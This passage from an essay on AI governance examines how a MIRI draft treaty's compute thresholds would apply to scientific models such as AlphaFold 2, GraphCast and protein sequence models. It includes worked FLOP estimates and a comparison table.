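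The exception makes sense only if he thought a biology-only AI could be useful before it became dangerous. He need not have thought that such an AI could do all of a biologist's work. AlphaFold 2 would meet his conditions, but Claude running a protein-design project would not, because Claude learned from general text and makes plans.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs and restrict research that advances general AI. Article VIII permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modeling, if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Article IV lets the treaty's technical body authorize exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical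 technology, even for training runs above the size limit. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions.

If excellence in any real-world domain required a model of the whole world, an exemption for medical technology would be either useless or a loophole for dangerous AI. The draft is consistent with the more careful version of the claim, that danger grows as a system approaches the limit of what anyone could do in medicine. Officials would still face the boundary problem of deciding where a specific application ends and general ability begins, and their decisions would have legal consequences.

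### AlphaFold and GraphCast under the draft treaty

The treaty measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. An upper limit for a past run is

FLOP ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds

AlphaFold 2's developers used 128 TPU v3 cores, as *Using the Whole Slice* (2026) confirms. TPUs are Google's AI chips, and each v3 chip has two cores and a peak rate of about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Eleven days of training is about 950,000 seconds, so the limit is 64 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 950,000, or 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The same calculation gives most of the other figures here:

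| Model | Training | FLOP | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 32 TPU v5 chips, 5 days | At most 6 × 10²¹ | Unrestricted |
| AlphaFold 2 | 64 TPU v3 chips, 11 days | At most 7.5 × 10²¹ | Unrestricted |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 chips, about 4 weeks | At most 2.1 × 10²² | Near the monitoring threshold |
| OpenFold3-preview 2 | 256 H100 chips, 14 days | At most 3 × 10²³ | Monitored |
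| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 768 A100 chips, about 5 months | About 6 × 10²³ | Monitored |

*AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives GenCast's training time, and the calculation assumes the fastest v5 chip. The figures for OpenFold3-preview 2, an open-source co-folding model, come from *STORM* (2026). The last row is for a large network trained on protein sequences and is an estimate from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

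Chips seldom run near their peak rate for weeks. If GraphCast's chips averaged less than 47% of that rate, its training run used less than 10²² FLOP. The figure for AlphaFold 2 covers only the final network, and excludes failed experiments and the earlier network whose predictions the team used as training data. Even so, Scher and colleagues put the general language model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 500 times the limit for AlphaFold 2.

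These two systems are therefore small enough to escape restriction without an exemption. The thresholds are the same regardless of what a network learns about. Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI by its abilities, but they use computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Larger scientific models might need the exceptions before long. Epoch AI found that the computing power used for leading specialized protein models has recently grown by about 2.2 times a year, though with a wide margin of error. At that rate, models would go from OpenFold3-preview 2's upper limit to the banned level in about a year and a half. Monitored runs would also be limited to approved techniques, which might slow scientists who need unusual network designs.

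*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals that set thresholds. The other three are looser and would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The models in the table are all far below these limits. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, was stricter on biology than on AI in general. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10²³ operations, and other models only above 10²⁶. The concern was misuse, and a model with no information about people can still help someone design a pathogen.

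The MIRI draft would affect the general models that coordinate narrow tools much more than the tools themselves. It would ban training new general models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of existing ones to 10²³ FLOP, although people could keep using the models they already had. Research agents could still run AlphaFold, and developers could still improve it, but the agents' own planning would improve much more slowly.
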